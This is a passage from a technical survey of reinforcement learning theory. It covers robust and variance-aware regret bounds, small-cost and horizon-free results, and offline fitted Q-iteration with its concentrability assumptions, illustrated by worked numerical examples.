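*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends GOLF to a learner whose environment may change after training. Its robust Bellman operator replaces the expected next value with the lowest expected next value over all transition distributions within a divergence $\sigma$ of the true one. The learner never observes these worst-case transitions, but by convex duality the minimum over distributions equals an optimum over two numbers for each state and action, in which the expectation is taken under the true transitions. The algorithm learns the two numbers as functions, inserts them into GOLF's loss, and otherwise follows GOLF.

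The regret, now measured against the best worst-case return, is of order $\sqrt{dH^2B^2K}$ up to logarithms and the size of the classes. Here $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension for the robust operator, and $B$ bounds the terms in the dual problem. The theorem assumes completeness under the robust operator and a class that can represent the dual functions. It also assumes that the worst-case transitions lead only to states reachable under the true transitions, since otherwise the number of samples can be exponential. For linear classes and total-variation distance, the bound is $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}$ times GOLF's. With $H=20$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the bound is 10 times larger, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes 100 times as many episodes.

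The worst-case return depends on Bellman errors along worst-case episodes, but the data come from the true environment. Earlier online bounds for the tabular case include a factor for the ratio between the two distributions. This theorem has the same mismatch but no such factor, so this part of the result calls for caution.

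## Regression that adapts to noise

UCRL-VTR sizes its confidence set as if every value target had a standard deviation of $H/2$, the maximum for its range. The actual noise is much smaller in most steps of an episode.

### The variances within one episode

Let $R$ be the total reward of an episode played with policy $\pi$, and suppose the rewards themselves are not random. Since $V_h^\pi(s_h)$ is the reward at step $h$ plus the expected value of the next state, the rewards telescope:

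$$R-V_1^\pi(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big]\Big).$$

Each term on the right is the noise in one value target. It has mean zero given the past, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)}\big(V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big)\Big]=\mathrm{Var}_\pi(R)\le\frac{H^2}{4},$$

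because $R$ lies between 0 and $H$. Bounding each variance separately would give $H^3/4$. For $H=20$, the two bounds are 100 and 2,000. A single transition can decide whether an episode earns 20 or nothing, but then the later ones have little left to decide.

The variances can still differ greatly from one observation to the next, but plain least squares weights every observation equally. Suppose a learner has $n$ measurements of a quantity with standard deviation 10 and another $n$ with standard deviation 1. The plain average of all $2n$ has variance $25.25/n$, while averaging only the less noisy half gives $1/n$. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance gives $0.99/n$.

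### UCRL-VTR$^+$

Zhou and colleagues apply this weighting to linear mixture models with step-dependent transitions. Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR$^+$, plans with bonuses as before, but at each step $h$ it fits

$$\hat\theta_k=\arg\min_\theta\ \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2+\sum_{i<k}\frac{\big(x_i^\top\theta-V_i(s_i')\big)^2}{\bar\sigma_i^2},$$

where $x_i$, $V_i$ and $s_i'$ are the features, value function and next state at that step of episode $i$.

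The learner has to estimate the variances, which it does using the identity $\mathrm{Var}(V)=\mathbb E[V^2]-(\mathbb E[V])^2$. In a linear mixture model, $\mathbb E[V^2]$ is linear in the same weights $\theta^\star$ as $\mathbb E[V]$, but its features are the expected squared values under the base models. The learner can therefore estimate $\mathbb E[V^2]$ with a second, unweighted regression with labels $V_i(s_i')^2$. In the earlier example, two equally weighted base models gave a 90% and a 20% chance of reaching a state worth 10. The features for the squared value are 90 and 20, so its mean is 55 and the variance is $55-5.5^2=24.75$.

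The learner adds a margin $E_i$ for the error of both regressions, so that with high probability it does not underestimate the variance, and sets

$$\bar\sigma_i^2=\max\Big\{\frac{H^2}{d},\ \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_i+E_i\Big\}.$$

The floor $H^2/d$ comes from the inequality that determines the width. For noise with variance at most $\sigma^2$ and absolute value at most $R$, Zhou and colleagues prove a Bernstein-type self-normalised inequality that bounds the accumulated noise by order $\sigma\sqrt d+R$ up to logarithms. The earlier inequality, which used only the range, gives $R\sqrt d$. Dividing the noise by $\bar\sigma_i$ makes its variance at most 1 and, because of the floor, its absolute value at most $\sqrt d$. The width is then of order $\sqrt d$, without the factor $H$.

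The factor returns in the bonuses, but only in proportion to each observation's noise. A bonus is the width times $\bar\sigma_i$ times the norm of the rescaled feature $x_i/\bar\sigma_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the elliptical potential lemma, applied to one matrix per step,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\lesssim\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{dH}\cdot\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\bar\sigma_{k,h}^2}.$$

If every $\bar\sigma_{k,h}$ were $H$, this would be $dH^2\sqrt K$, the rate of UCRL-VTR with step-dependent transitions. Instead, the variances contribute order $H^2K$ to the sum and the floor contributes $H^3K/d$. (The optimistic value function is not the value function of the policy $\pi_k$. But its variance is larger by at most $2H$ times the expected overestimate at the next state, and the overestimates add up to a lower-order term.) The result is

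$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\lesssim\sqrt{d^2H^3K+dH^4K}+d^2H^3+d^3H^2 .$$

When $d\ge H$ and $T\ge d^4H^2+d^3H^3$, this bound simplifies to $d\sqrt{H^3K}=dH\sqrt T$, which is a factor of $\sqrt H$ smaller than the UCRL-VTR bound. For $d=H=20$, the condition on $T$ requires at least 6.4 million episodes. The running example, with $d=10$ and $H=20$, does not satisfy $d\ge H$, but its bound still improves on UCRL-VTR's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it guarantees an average regret of 1 per episode after about 4.5 million episodes, compared with 16 million for UCRL-VTR.

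### A chain of bandit problems

The matching lower bound uses a chain of $H$ states with zero reward. At each state, the learner chooses a vector $a$ of $d-1$ signs. It then moves to a goal state with probability $1/H+\langle\mu_h,a\rangle$, and otherwise to the next state in the chain. The goal state gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The entries of the unknown vector $\mu_h$ are $\pm\Delta$, with $\Delta$ of order $1/\sqrt{HK}$, which is too small for the learner to determine the signs of all its entries in $K$ episodes.

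About 60% of episodes are still on the chain halfway through, so the learner faces about $H/2$ separate bandit problems, in each of which a jump is worth order $H$. Its regret is of order $d\sqrt{HK}$ on each problem and $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ in total. At every step, a jump with probability $1/H$ and value $H$ has variance about $H$, so the variances sum to order $H^2$, the most that the total-variance bound allows.

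The theorem requires $d\ge4$, $H\ge3$ and $K\ge(d-1)^2H/2$, which means at least 810 episodes in the running example. A further condition on $K$ matters only if the maximum length the class allows for weight vectors is barely above 1. The same chain is also a linear MDP with $d+1$ features, so the bound also applies to linear MDPs.

### Moving the cover into lower-order terms

LSVI-UCB for linear MDPs has a regret bound of $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, which exceeds the lower bound of $\sqrt{d^2H^3K}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. Weighting the regression by inverse variance removes the $\sqrt{H}$. The $\sqrt{d}$ comes from a union bound over the value functions the learner could produce, which is needed because these functions depend on the data.

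LSVI-UCB++, introduced in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, removes the extra dependence on $d$ caused by covering the value functions. It splits each optimistic value function $V_k$ into $V^\star$ and the difference $V_k-V^\star$. The optimal value function $V^\star$ does not depend on the data, so bounding its noise requires no cover and contributes a width of order $\sqrt d$. The difference does require a cover, with a log covering number of order $d^3H$ after order $dH$ updates, but its variance shrinks as the learner improves, which limits how much the cover adds to the width.

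The algorithm makes $\bar\sigma^2$ at least $d^3H$ times a bound on the variance of $V_k-V^\star$. After weighting, this variance is at most $1/(d^3H)$, which cancels the log covering number. Since the learner does not know $V^\star$, it also maintains a pessimistic value function that lies below $V^\star$ and bounds the variance using the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Each weight is fixed once its observation is recorded, so it must remain valid for all later value functions. The algorithm therefore never lets the optimistic estimates increase or the pessimistic ones decrease.

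LSVI-UCB++ gives less weight to observations in directions where it has little data, so that no single observation can shift the estimate much. With this weighting, it does not need the floor $H^2/d$, and its leading term does not require $d\ge H$.

*VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022) independently reached the same leading rate. For general function classes that satisfy completeness, its regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3D\,K\log N}$, where $D$ is a version of the eluder dimension for weighted regression. This is a factor of $\sqrt H$ below GOLF's bound. VOQL uses bonuses, so it avoids GOLF's search over a confidence set. The complexity of the bonuses affects only a lower-order term in the regret bound.

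The lower-order terms are enormous. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the bounds are

$$d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8\ \text{ for LSVI-UCB++},\qquad d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^6H^6\ \text{ for VOQL}.$$

For $d=10$ and $H=20$, the additive terms are about $2.6\times10^{17}$ and $6.4\times10^{13}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, VOQL's bound falls below LSVI-UCB's only after about $3\times10^{19}$ episodes. These results establish how regret grows in the long run, but LSVI-UCB has the better guarantee for any realistic number of episodes.

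### When every mistake is costly

Regret of order $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable only because the hard problems get harder as $K$ grows, as the shrinking $\Delta$ in the chain does. With a fixed minimum gap, $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$, the regret grows only logarithmically, as it does for UCRL-VTR. For LSVI-UCB, He and colleagues proved a bound of order $d^3H^5\log T/\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove for LSVI-UCB++ that

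$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}(K)]\lesssim\Big(\frac{d^2H^3}{\mathrm{gap}_{\min}}+d^6H^5\Big)\log^3(1+dHK).$$

Only episodes with at least one suboptimal action lose reward. Let $L$ be their number, and let $X$ be the sum of the learner's overestimates at the first such action in each of them. Optimism makes each of these overestimates at least $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$, so $L\le X/\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$. Applying the total-variance argument only to the remainder of these episodes gives the usual bound with $L$ in place of $K$, and therefore

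$$X\lesssim d\sqrt{H^3L}+d^6H^5\le d\sqrt{\frac{H^3X}{\mathrm{gap}_{\min}}}+d^6H^5 .$$

Solving for $X$ gives the theorem. The second term is again large, at $3.2\times10^{12}$ in the running example. Ignoring logarithms, the new bound is better than the old LSVI-UCB bound only if the gap is below about 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the first term is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for algorithms that use LSVI-UCB's kind of bonus. Their lower bound for arbitrary algorithms is of order $dH^3\log K/\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$, so a different way of exploring might still reduce the regret by a factor of $d$. Some earlier algorithms have regret that, with probability $1-\delta$, stops growing. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns expected regret, because bounding expected regret requires $\delta$ to shrink as $K$ grows.

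### Log loss and small costs

Changing the loss function can have an effect similar to weighting without any variance estimates. Suppose the learner minimises non-negative costs that sum to at most 1 per episode. A cost with mean $p$ has variance at most $p(1-p)$, so if the best policy has expected cost near zero, there is little noise near the optimum. A first-order, or small-cost, bound uses this to limit regret to order $\sqrt{v^\star K}$, where $v^\star$ is the optimal expected cost.

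In a one-step problem, let $f_k$ be the cost the learner predicts for its action in round $k$, and $\eta_k$ the true mean cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_k|f_k-\eta_k|\le\sqrt{\sum_k(f_k+\eta_k)}\ \sqrt{\sum_k\frac{(f_k-\eta_k)^2}{f_k+\eta_k}} .$$

An optimistic learner's predictions are at most $v^\star$, and its true costs sum to $Kv^\star$ plus the regret. The first factor is therefore about $\sqrt{Kv^\star}$, and the loss function has to control the second. The log loss of a prediction $f$ for an observed cost $y$ is $-y\log f-(1-y)\log(1-f)$. Bakhtiari and colleagues show that its expected excess over the loss of predicting the true mean $\eta$ is at least half of $(f-\eta)^2/(f+\eta)$. For squared loss, the expected excess is only $(f-\eta)^2$, which becomes arbitrarily small relative to $(f-\eta)^2/(f+\eta)$ as $f$ and $\eta$ approach zero. Foster and Krishnamurthy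 proved in 2021 that regression with squared loss cannot give small-cost bounds.

For example, let the true mean cost be $\eta = 0.001$ and the prediction be $f = 0.01$. The expected excess loss per observation is 0.000081 for squared loss and about 0.0067 for log loss. If both losses had the same rejection threshold, log loss would rule out the wrong prediction with about an eightieth of the data. When $f$ is close to $\eta$, the excess log loss is approximately $(f-\eta)^2/(2\eta(1-\eta))$, which is the squared error divided by twice the largest variance that a cost with mean $\eta$ can have.

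Bakhtiari and colleagues' algorithm, $\ell$-GOLF, replaces the squared loss in GOLF with a general loss $\ell$. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{Hv^\star K\,\Gamma}$ plus lower-order terms, where $\Gamma$ combines an eluder dimension, summed over the steps, with the log covering number. It still assumes realizability and completeness and, like GOLF, must search over the confidence set.

For logistic models with weights of length up to $S$, the usual eluder dimension grows exponentially in $S$, which could undo the gain from an optimal cost as low as about $e^{-S}$. Bakhtiari and colleagues therefore localise the dimension. They call an input independent of earlier ones at scale $\omega$ if some candidate has a total expected excess loss of at most $\omega$ on the earlier inputs but more than $\omega$ on the new one. The localised dimension considers only scales between $\varepsilon$ and a cutoff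 $\sigma$, rather than all scales above $\varepsilon$ as the ordinary dimension does. For logistic models with $\sigma$ at most $e^{-S}/12$, it is only of order $d\log(1+S^2/\varepsilon)$.

Larger excess losses can occur only a limited number of times, and each is at most 1, so they add a term that grows at most logarithmically with $K$. In the one-step logistic problem, the leading term is of order $d\sqrt{Sv^\star K}$ up to logarithms. For $S=10$ and an optimal cost of 1 in 22,000, the factor $\sqrt{v^\star}$ reduces this term about 150-fold. The exponential dependence is now in the added term, which is a large multiple of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, so the gain appears only in long runs.

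### Removing the horizon

If the total reward is at most 1 per episode, the variances in an episode add up to at most $\tfrac14$, however long the episode is. If all steps also share the same transitions, a linear mixture model has only $d$ unknown weights, and the weighted-regression calculation suggests a rate of $\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt K=d\sqrt K$. Agarwal and colleagues list this horizon-free rate for HF-UCRL-VTR$^+$, which Zhou and Gu introduced in 2022. With step-dependent transitions, the lower bound is $d\sqrt{HK}$ on this reward scale, which rules out a horizon-free rate.

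In 2024, Long and colleagues gave the first horizon-free bound for linear MDPs, $\sqrt{d^{11}K}$. It is smaller than $d\sqrt{HK}$ only if $H>d^9$, which with ten features requires episodes of more than a billion steps.

The table lists leading terms, ignoring logarithmic factors, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. This scaling multiplies the horizon-free rates by $H$.

| Problem | Transitions | Regret | Algorithm | Matching lower bound |
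|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | step-dependent | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | MVP | yes, for every $K$ |
| Linear mixture | step-dependent | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ | UCRL-VTR$^+$ | yes, for $d\ge H$ and large $K$ |
| Linear mixture | shared | $dH\sqrt K$ | HF-UCRL-VTR$^+$ | not covered by the chain |
| Linear MDP | step-dependent | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ | LSVI-UCB++, VOQL | yes, for large $K$ |
| General class | step-dependent | $\sqrt{H^3D\,K\log N}$ | VOQL | only in special cases |

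Long and colleagues extend these ideas to continuous problems in which similar states and actions have similar transitions, using Bernstein-type bonuses. If $D_{SA}$ is the dimension of the state-action space, their regret grows with the horizon as $H^{(D_{SA}+3)/(D_{SA}+2)}$, compared with $H^3$ for the previous algorithm of this kind. For processes without episodes, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives the first algorithm whose regret is minimax-optimal and shrinks with the variance. Its lower bounds show that a learner with prior knowledge can do better than one without.

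Variance-dependent guarantees may not require variance estimates. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) obtains nearly horizon-free, variance-dependent bounds for general model classes by fitting the transition model with ordinary maximum likelihood. This applies log loss to the next state, so the method does not use value targets and needs a model that assigns probabilities to whole states.

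## Learning from a fixed dataset that covers every policy

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset of transitions and must output a policy without collecting more data. For example, a hospital learning a treatment policy from old records can't try unusual treatments to see what happens.

The most direct approach is to reweight recorded episodes. If a policy $\pi_D$ collected the data, the learner can estimate the return of another policy $\pi$ by multiplying each episode's return by $\prod_h\pi(a_h\mid s_h)/\pi_D(a_h\mid s_h)$ and averaging. The estimate is unbiased, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that it can be very inaccurate over long horizons. In a process with one state and two actions, suppose $\pi_D$ chooses between the actions by flipping a fair coin at every step. For a policy that always takes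 the first action, an episode has weight $2^H$ if the coin chose that action every time and 0 otherwise. With $H=30$, only about one episode in a billion has nonzero weight, although a few hundred transitions would be enough to estimate the reward of each action. Methods that learn value functions use the fact that all these episodes pass through the same state, which reweighting ignores, so they need data that cover the relevant states and actions, not whole episodes.

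### Relabel, regress, repeat

The standard analysis concerns a process that never ends and discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$, and the Bellman operator is

$$(\mathcal Tf)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}V_f(s')\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The dataset has $n$ transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, whose state-action pairs are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$. Fitted Q-iteration starts from any $f_0$ in a class $\mathcal F$ of functions with values between 0 and $V_{\max}$. In iteration $k$ it labels every transition with $r+\gamma V_{f_{k-1}}(s')$ and sets

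$$f_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma V_{f_{k-1}}(s')\big)^2 .$$

After the last iteration it outputs the greedy policy $\pi_{f_k}$. The episodic version described earlier runs one regression per step of the episode, whereas this version repeats the regression on the same data until the influence of $f_0$ is negligible.

The theory goes back to *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008), where the learner has a simulator. It draws a set of states, simulates several next states for each action, averages the resulting labels, takes the maximum over actions and fits a function of the state alone. The maximum of several noisy averages tends to be too high, which makes the rate slightly worse than that of ordinary regression. Fitting action values avoids this bias, because the label $r+\gamma V_{f_{k-1}}(s')$ has mean exactly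 $(\mathcal Tf_{k-1})(s,a)$. Munos and Szepesvári also compared drawing fresh samples in every iteration with reusing one set. Reuse did no serious harm, and for $\gamma$ close to 1, where many iterations have to share the samples, it gave smaller errors from fewer samples. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) had already analysed a variant that learns from a single recorded trajectory. Because this variant can't compare every action in a continuous set, it searches a restricted set of policies for the one with the highest average value.

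The iteration can diverge even when $\mathcal F$ contains $Q^\star$. Munos and Szepesvári cite counterexamples from the 1990s, and a simple version has two states. The first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. Let the class consist of functions with value $w$ at the first state and $2w$ at the second, for any number $w$. Both labels are $2\gamma w$, and with equal amounts of data on the two states the best fit is $w'=\tfrac65\gamma w$. For $\gamma=0.9$, every iteration multiplies $w$ by 1.08. The data cover both states and contain no noise. The iteration diverges because applying $\mathcal T$ to a function in the class gives the two states equal values, which no function in the class does unless $w=0$.

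The guarantee therefore assumes Bellman completeness, meaning here that $\mathcal Tf\in\mathcal F$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$. Foster and colleagues proved that realizability and good coverage can't replace this assumption in general, a result that *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) cites.

### The proof

Chen and Jiang give a proof for a finite class $\mathcal F$. The root-mean-square size of a function $g$ under a distribution $\nu$ is $\|g\|_\nu=\sqrt{\mathbb E_\nu[g(s,a)^2]}$.

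The proof begins with the regression error of one iteration. For a fixed target function $f$, fitting the labels $r+\gamma V_f(s')$ is an ordinary regression with true mean $\mathcal Tf$, so the earlier argument from Bernstein's inequality gives the fast rate. The learner's target $f_{k-1}$ is not fixed, because it came from the same data. But it is one of the $|\mathcal F|$ functions in a class that existed before the data did. A union bound over all pairs of a target and a candidate therefore covers every iteration at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $k$,

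$$\|f_k-\mathcal Tf_{k-1}\|_\mu\le e_n,\qquad e_n^2=\frac{56\,V_{\max}^2}{3n}\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|^2}{\delta}.$$

Reusing the data only squares $|\mathcal F|$ in the bound, which doubles the $\log|\mathcal F|$ term. The increase is larger for LSVI-UCB because it must also cover its bonuses.

Next, the proof moves this error from $\mu$ to the distributions that policies generate. Call a distribution over states and actions admissible if some policy, possibly one that changes over time, produces it at some time step. Concentrability is the smallest number $C$ such that

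$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C\quad\text{for every admissible }\nu\text{ and every }(s,a).$$

Replacing $\nu(s,a)$ by $C\mu(s,a)$ in the average of $g^2$ gives $\|g\|_\nu\le\sqrt C\,\|g\|_\mu$ for any function $g$. The proof uses coverage only for this change of measure.

The errors of successive iterations then accumulate. For an admissible $\nu$, the triangle inequality and $Q^\star=\mathcal TQ^\star$ give

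$$\|f_k-Q^\star\|_\nu\le\|f_k-\mathcal Tf_{k-1}\|_\nu+\|\mathcal Tf_{k-1}-\mathcal TQ^\star\|_\nu\le\sqrt C\,e_n+\gamma\,\|f_{k-1}-Q^\star\|_{\nu'} .$$

To sample from $\nu'$, draw a pair from $\nu$, move to the next state, and take the action $a$ with the largest value of $\max\{f_{k-1}(s',a),Q^\star(s',a)\}$. At that action, the two functions differ by at least as much as their maxima do. Since $\nu'$ is also admissible, the same inequality applies to it, and repeating the step $k$ times gives

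$$\|f_k-Q^\star\|_\nu\le\frac{\sqrt C\,e_n}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^kV_{\max}.$$

Finally, the performance difference lemma turns the distance to $Q^\star$ into lost reward. At each time step the greedy policy loses at most the error of $f_k$ at the optimal action plus its error at the action it takes. Both errors are averages under admissible distributions, and the discounted sum over time steps contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

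$$V^\star(s_1)-V^{\pi_{f_k}}(s_1)\le\frac{2\sqrt C\,e_n}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\gamma^kV_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof needs coverage of some odd policies that nobody would use in practice. One of them follows $\pi_{f_k}$ for a while, takes one optimal action, and then always picks the action with the highest value under either $Q^\star$ or an earlier iterate. The learner can't list these policies in advance, so the assumption requires coverage of every policy.

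If each iteration's error were at most $e$ at every state, no coverage condition would be necessary, and the eventual loss would be at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) starts from this classical bound. Regression controls only an average error, so its bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt C$.

### How much data the bound requires

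Setting the first term equal to $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ and letting $k$ grow gives a sample size of order

$$n\approx\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the highest possible return. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $C=20$, a million functions and $\delta=0.01$, the highest possible return is 10 and the logarithm is 18.4. The formula then gives $n$ as about 370 million transitions for a policy whose return is within 1 of the optimum. It omits a constant, and with the constants from the proof, $n$ is about 48 billion. The second term falls below 1% of $V_{\max}$ after 73 iterations, so making it small takes little computation.

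The learner needs $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many samples to keep the loss below a fixed number of reward units instead of a fraction of $V_{\max}$.

The episodic version has a loss bound smaller by a factor of the horizon, as the earlier decomposition showed. Duan and colleagues bound its loss by $2H\sqrt{C\,\mathcal E}$, where $\mathcal E$ is the squared Bellman error averaged over the data and the steps. When $H$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ are both 10, each episodic regression needs about a hundredth as many transitions as the discounted version, and the ten regressions together need about a tenth as many.

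Completeness rarely holds exactly. Munos and Szepesvári call the largest distance between $\mathcal Tf$ and the class, over all $f\in\mathcal F$, the inherent Bellman error. In the two-state example it is infinite, because the misfit grows with $w$. If this distance is at most $b$ in root-mean-square terms under $\mu$, the bound of Chen and Jiang gains the term

$$\frac{2\sqrt C\,b}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

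which more data do not reduce. For $C=20$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the multiplier is 894, so a misfit of a thousandth of $V_{\max}$ already contributes 89% of the highest possible return. The bound also gains a term that shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, but it is a geometric mean of the other two and never dominates. Earlier analyses, including that of Munos and Szepesvári, had an error of order $n^{-1/4}$ even for a complete class. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

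### Subtracting the estimated variance

Chen and Jiang also analyse an algorithm that searches for a function with small Bellman error directly. Write $\mathcal L(g;f)$ for the average squared error of $g$ on the labels $r+\gamma V_f(s')$. Like GOLF, the algorithm removes the double-sampling variance by subtracting the error of the best fit to the same labels. It solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\big[\mathcal L(f;f)-\mathcal L(g;f)\big],$$

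where the second class $\mathcal G$ must contain $\mathcal Tf$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$.

If $\mathcal G=\mathcal F$, the difference is never negative, because $g$ can equal $f$. It is zero exactly when $f$ is the best fit to its own labels. Such an $f$ is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration, because the next regression can return it again. If fitted Q-iteration settles on a fixed point, that point therefore also solves the minimax problem. If the minimum of the difference over $f$ is above zero, no fixed point exists and fitted Q-iteration keeps oscillating, but the minimax problem still has a solution. The guarantee for fitted Q-iteration still holds in this case, because its proof doesn't require the iterates to converge.

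For the minimax algorithm, Chen and Jiang prove a sample bound of the same order, with $|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|$ in place of $|\mathcal F|$. The earlier decomposition gives a better one. The output $f$ has a small Bellman error of its own, so

$$V^\star(s_1)-V^{\pi_f}(s_1)\le\frac{2\sqrt C}{1-\gamma}\,\|f-\mathcal Tf\|_\mu ,$$

and the sample size grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. For $\gamma=0.9$ that is a hundredfold saving. In exchange, the learner has to solve a nested optimisation problem in which $f$ appears in both the prediction and the target, instead of a series of ordinary regressions.

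### Environments that no dataset can cover

A dataset that omits an important action is useless for judging that action. Chen and Jiang prove the stronger result that, in some environments, learning is infeasible even if the learner can choose the data distribution.

The environment is a tree in which each of $A$ actions leads to a different branch, down to a depth $H$ of about $1/(1-\gamma)$. Only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12$, except one, which does so with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The learner knows the tree but not which leaf is better. Finding that leaf is the same problem as finding the best of $A^H$ slot machines, which takes on the order of $A^H\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For two actions, depth 30, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about $5\times10^{11}$ samples.

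The function class doesn't cause the difficulty. It contains one candidate $Q^\star$ for each possible position of the better leaf, so $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is only $30\ln2\approx21$, and a second class of similar size satisfies completeness. Collecting the data adaptively would not help either, because the lower bound also holds for learners that explore. Any offline algorithm, with any data distribution, is a special case of such a learner because the transitions are known and deterministic.

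The upper bound for fitted Q-iteration is consistent with this result because $C\ge A^H$ in the tree for every dataset. For each leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, while any $\mu$ gives at least one leaf a probability of at most $A^{-H}$. Assuming a small $C$ therefore restricts the environment as well as the data.

Many large environments satisfy it. Suppose a robot moves among a small number of hidden positions and sees a camera image drawn at random for its current position, and suppose the image is enough to predict what follows. There may be more possible images than any dataset could contain, but Chen and Jiang show that some data distribution has

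$$C\le(\text{number of hidden positions})\times(\text{number of actions}).$$

With 100 positions and 4 actions, $C$ is at most 400. In the proof, each policy at each time step gives a vector of probabilities over positions. Among the largest linearly independent sets of these vectors, we choose one that spans the greatest volume. Every other vector is then a combination of the chosen ones with coefficients between $-1$ and $1$, since a larger coefficient would allow a swap that increases the volume. An equal mixture of the $m$ chosen distributions therefore gives every image at least $1/m$ of the probability that any policy gives it, and $m$ is at most 100, the number of positions. Choosing actions uniformly contributes the other factor of 4.

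The result shows that a good data distribution exists, but a given dataset may not follow it. The smallest $C$ over all data distributions is the environment's coverability, which also matters for online learning.

### Other ways to measure coverage

Munos and Szepesvári use a less strict coefficient. Let $c(m)$ be the largest ratio to $\mu$ that any sequence of policies can produce after exactly $m$ steps from a given starting distribution. Their discounted-average concentrability is

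$$(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1}m\,\gamma^{m-1}c(m),$$

a weighted average in which the distant future counts for little. If $c(m)=1.05^m$, the largest ratio is infinite, but for $\gamma=0.9$ the average is only about 3.5. The coefficient is finite in every finite process, and also whenever the next state always has a bounded probability density, as is typical of resource allocation problems. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) adds processes whose top Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast nearby trajectories separate, is finite. A finite coefficient can still be far too large to be useful. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the resulting bound, in which the coefficient multiplies the inherent Bellman error much as $C$ does above. Conditions of this type remain common: *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are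 Functions* (2026) offers them as a way to satisfy one of its assumptions.

Density ratios also ignore the function class. The proof for fitted Q-iteration applies the change of measure only to differences $f-\mathcal Tf'$ with $f,f'\in\mathcal F$, so it is enough that

$$\|f-\mathcal Tf'\|_\nu\le\sqrt C\,\|f-\mathcal Tf'\|_\mu\quad\text{for all }f,f'\in\mathcal F .$$

Suppose every function in $\mathcal F$ depends on a state only through its group, and states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. If the data are spread evenly over the groups and actions, $C$ is at most the number of group-action pairs, even if the dataset omits most individual states.

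Linear classes behave similarly. If completeness holds, every difference $f-\mathcal Tf'$ is linear in the features, so data on some states constrain the error at others. For example, if the data contain two state-action pairs in equal proportion, with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a policy visits a third pair with features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the density ratio is infinite. But a linear error with weights $(u_1,u_2)$ has mean square $\tfrac12(u_1^2+u_2^2)$ on the data and $\tfrac14(u_1+u_2)^2$ at the third pair. The second value is never larger than the first, so $C=1$ is enough.

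The minimax algorithm requires the inequality only for a function and its own update, $f'=f$. Chen and Jiang could not adapt the proof for fitted Q-iteration to this weaker condition, and they left open whether the two algorithms differ in what they require. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) uses the weaker form and defines its coefficient as the largest ratio of the squared Bellman error under a single target policy to that under the data.

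### When bad policies inflate the coefficient

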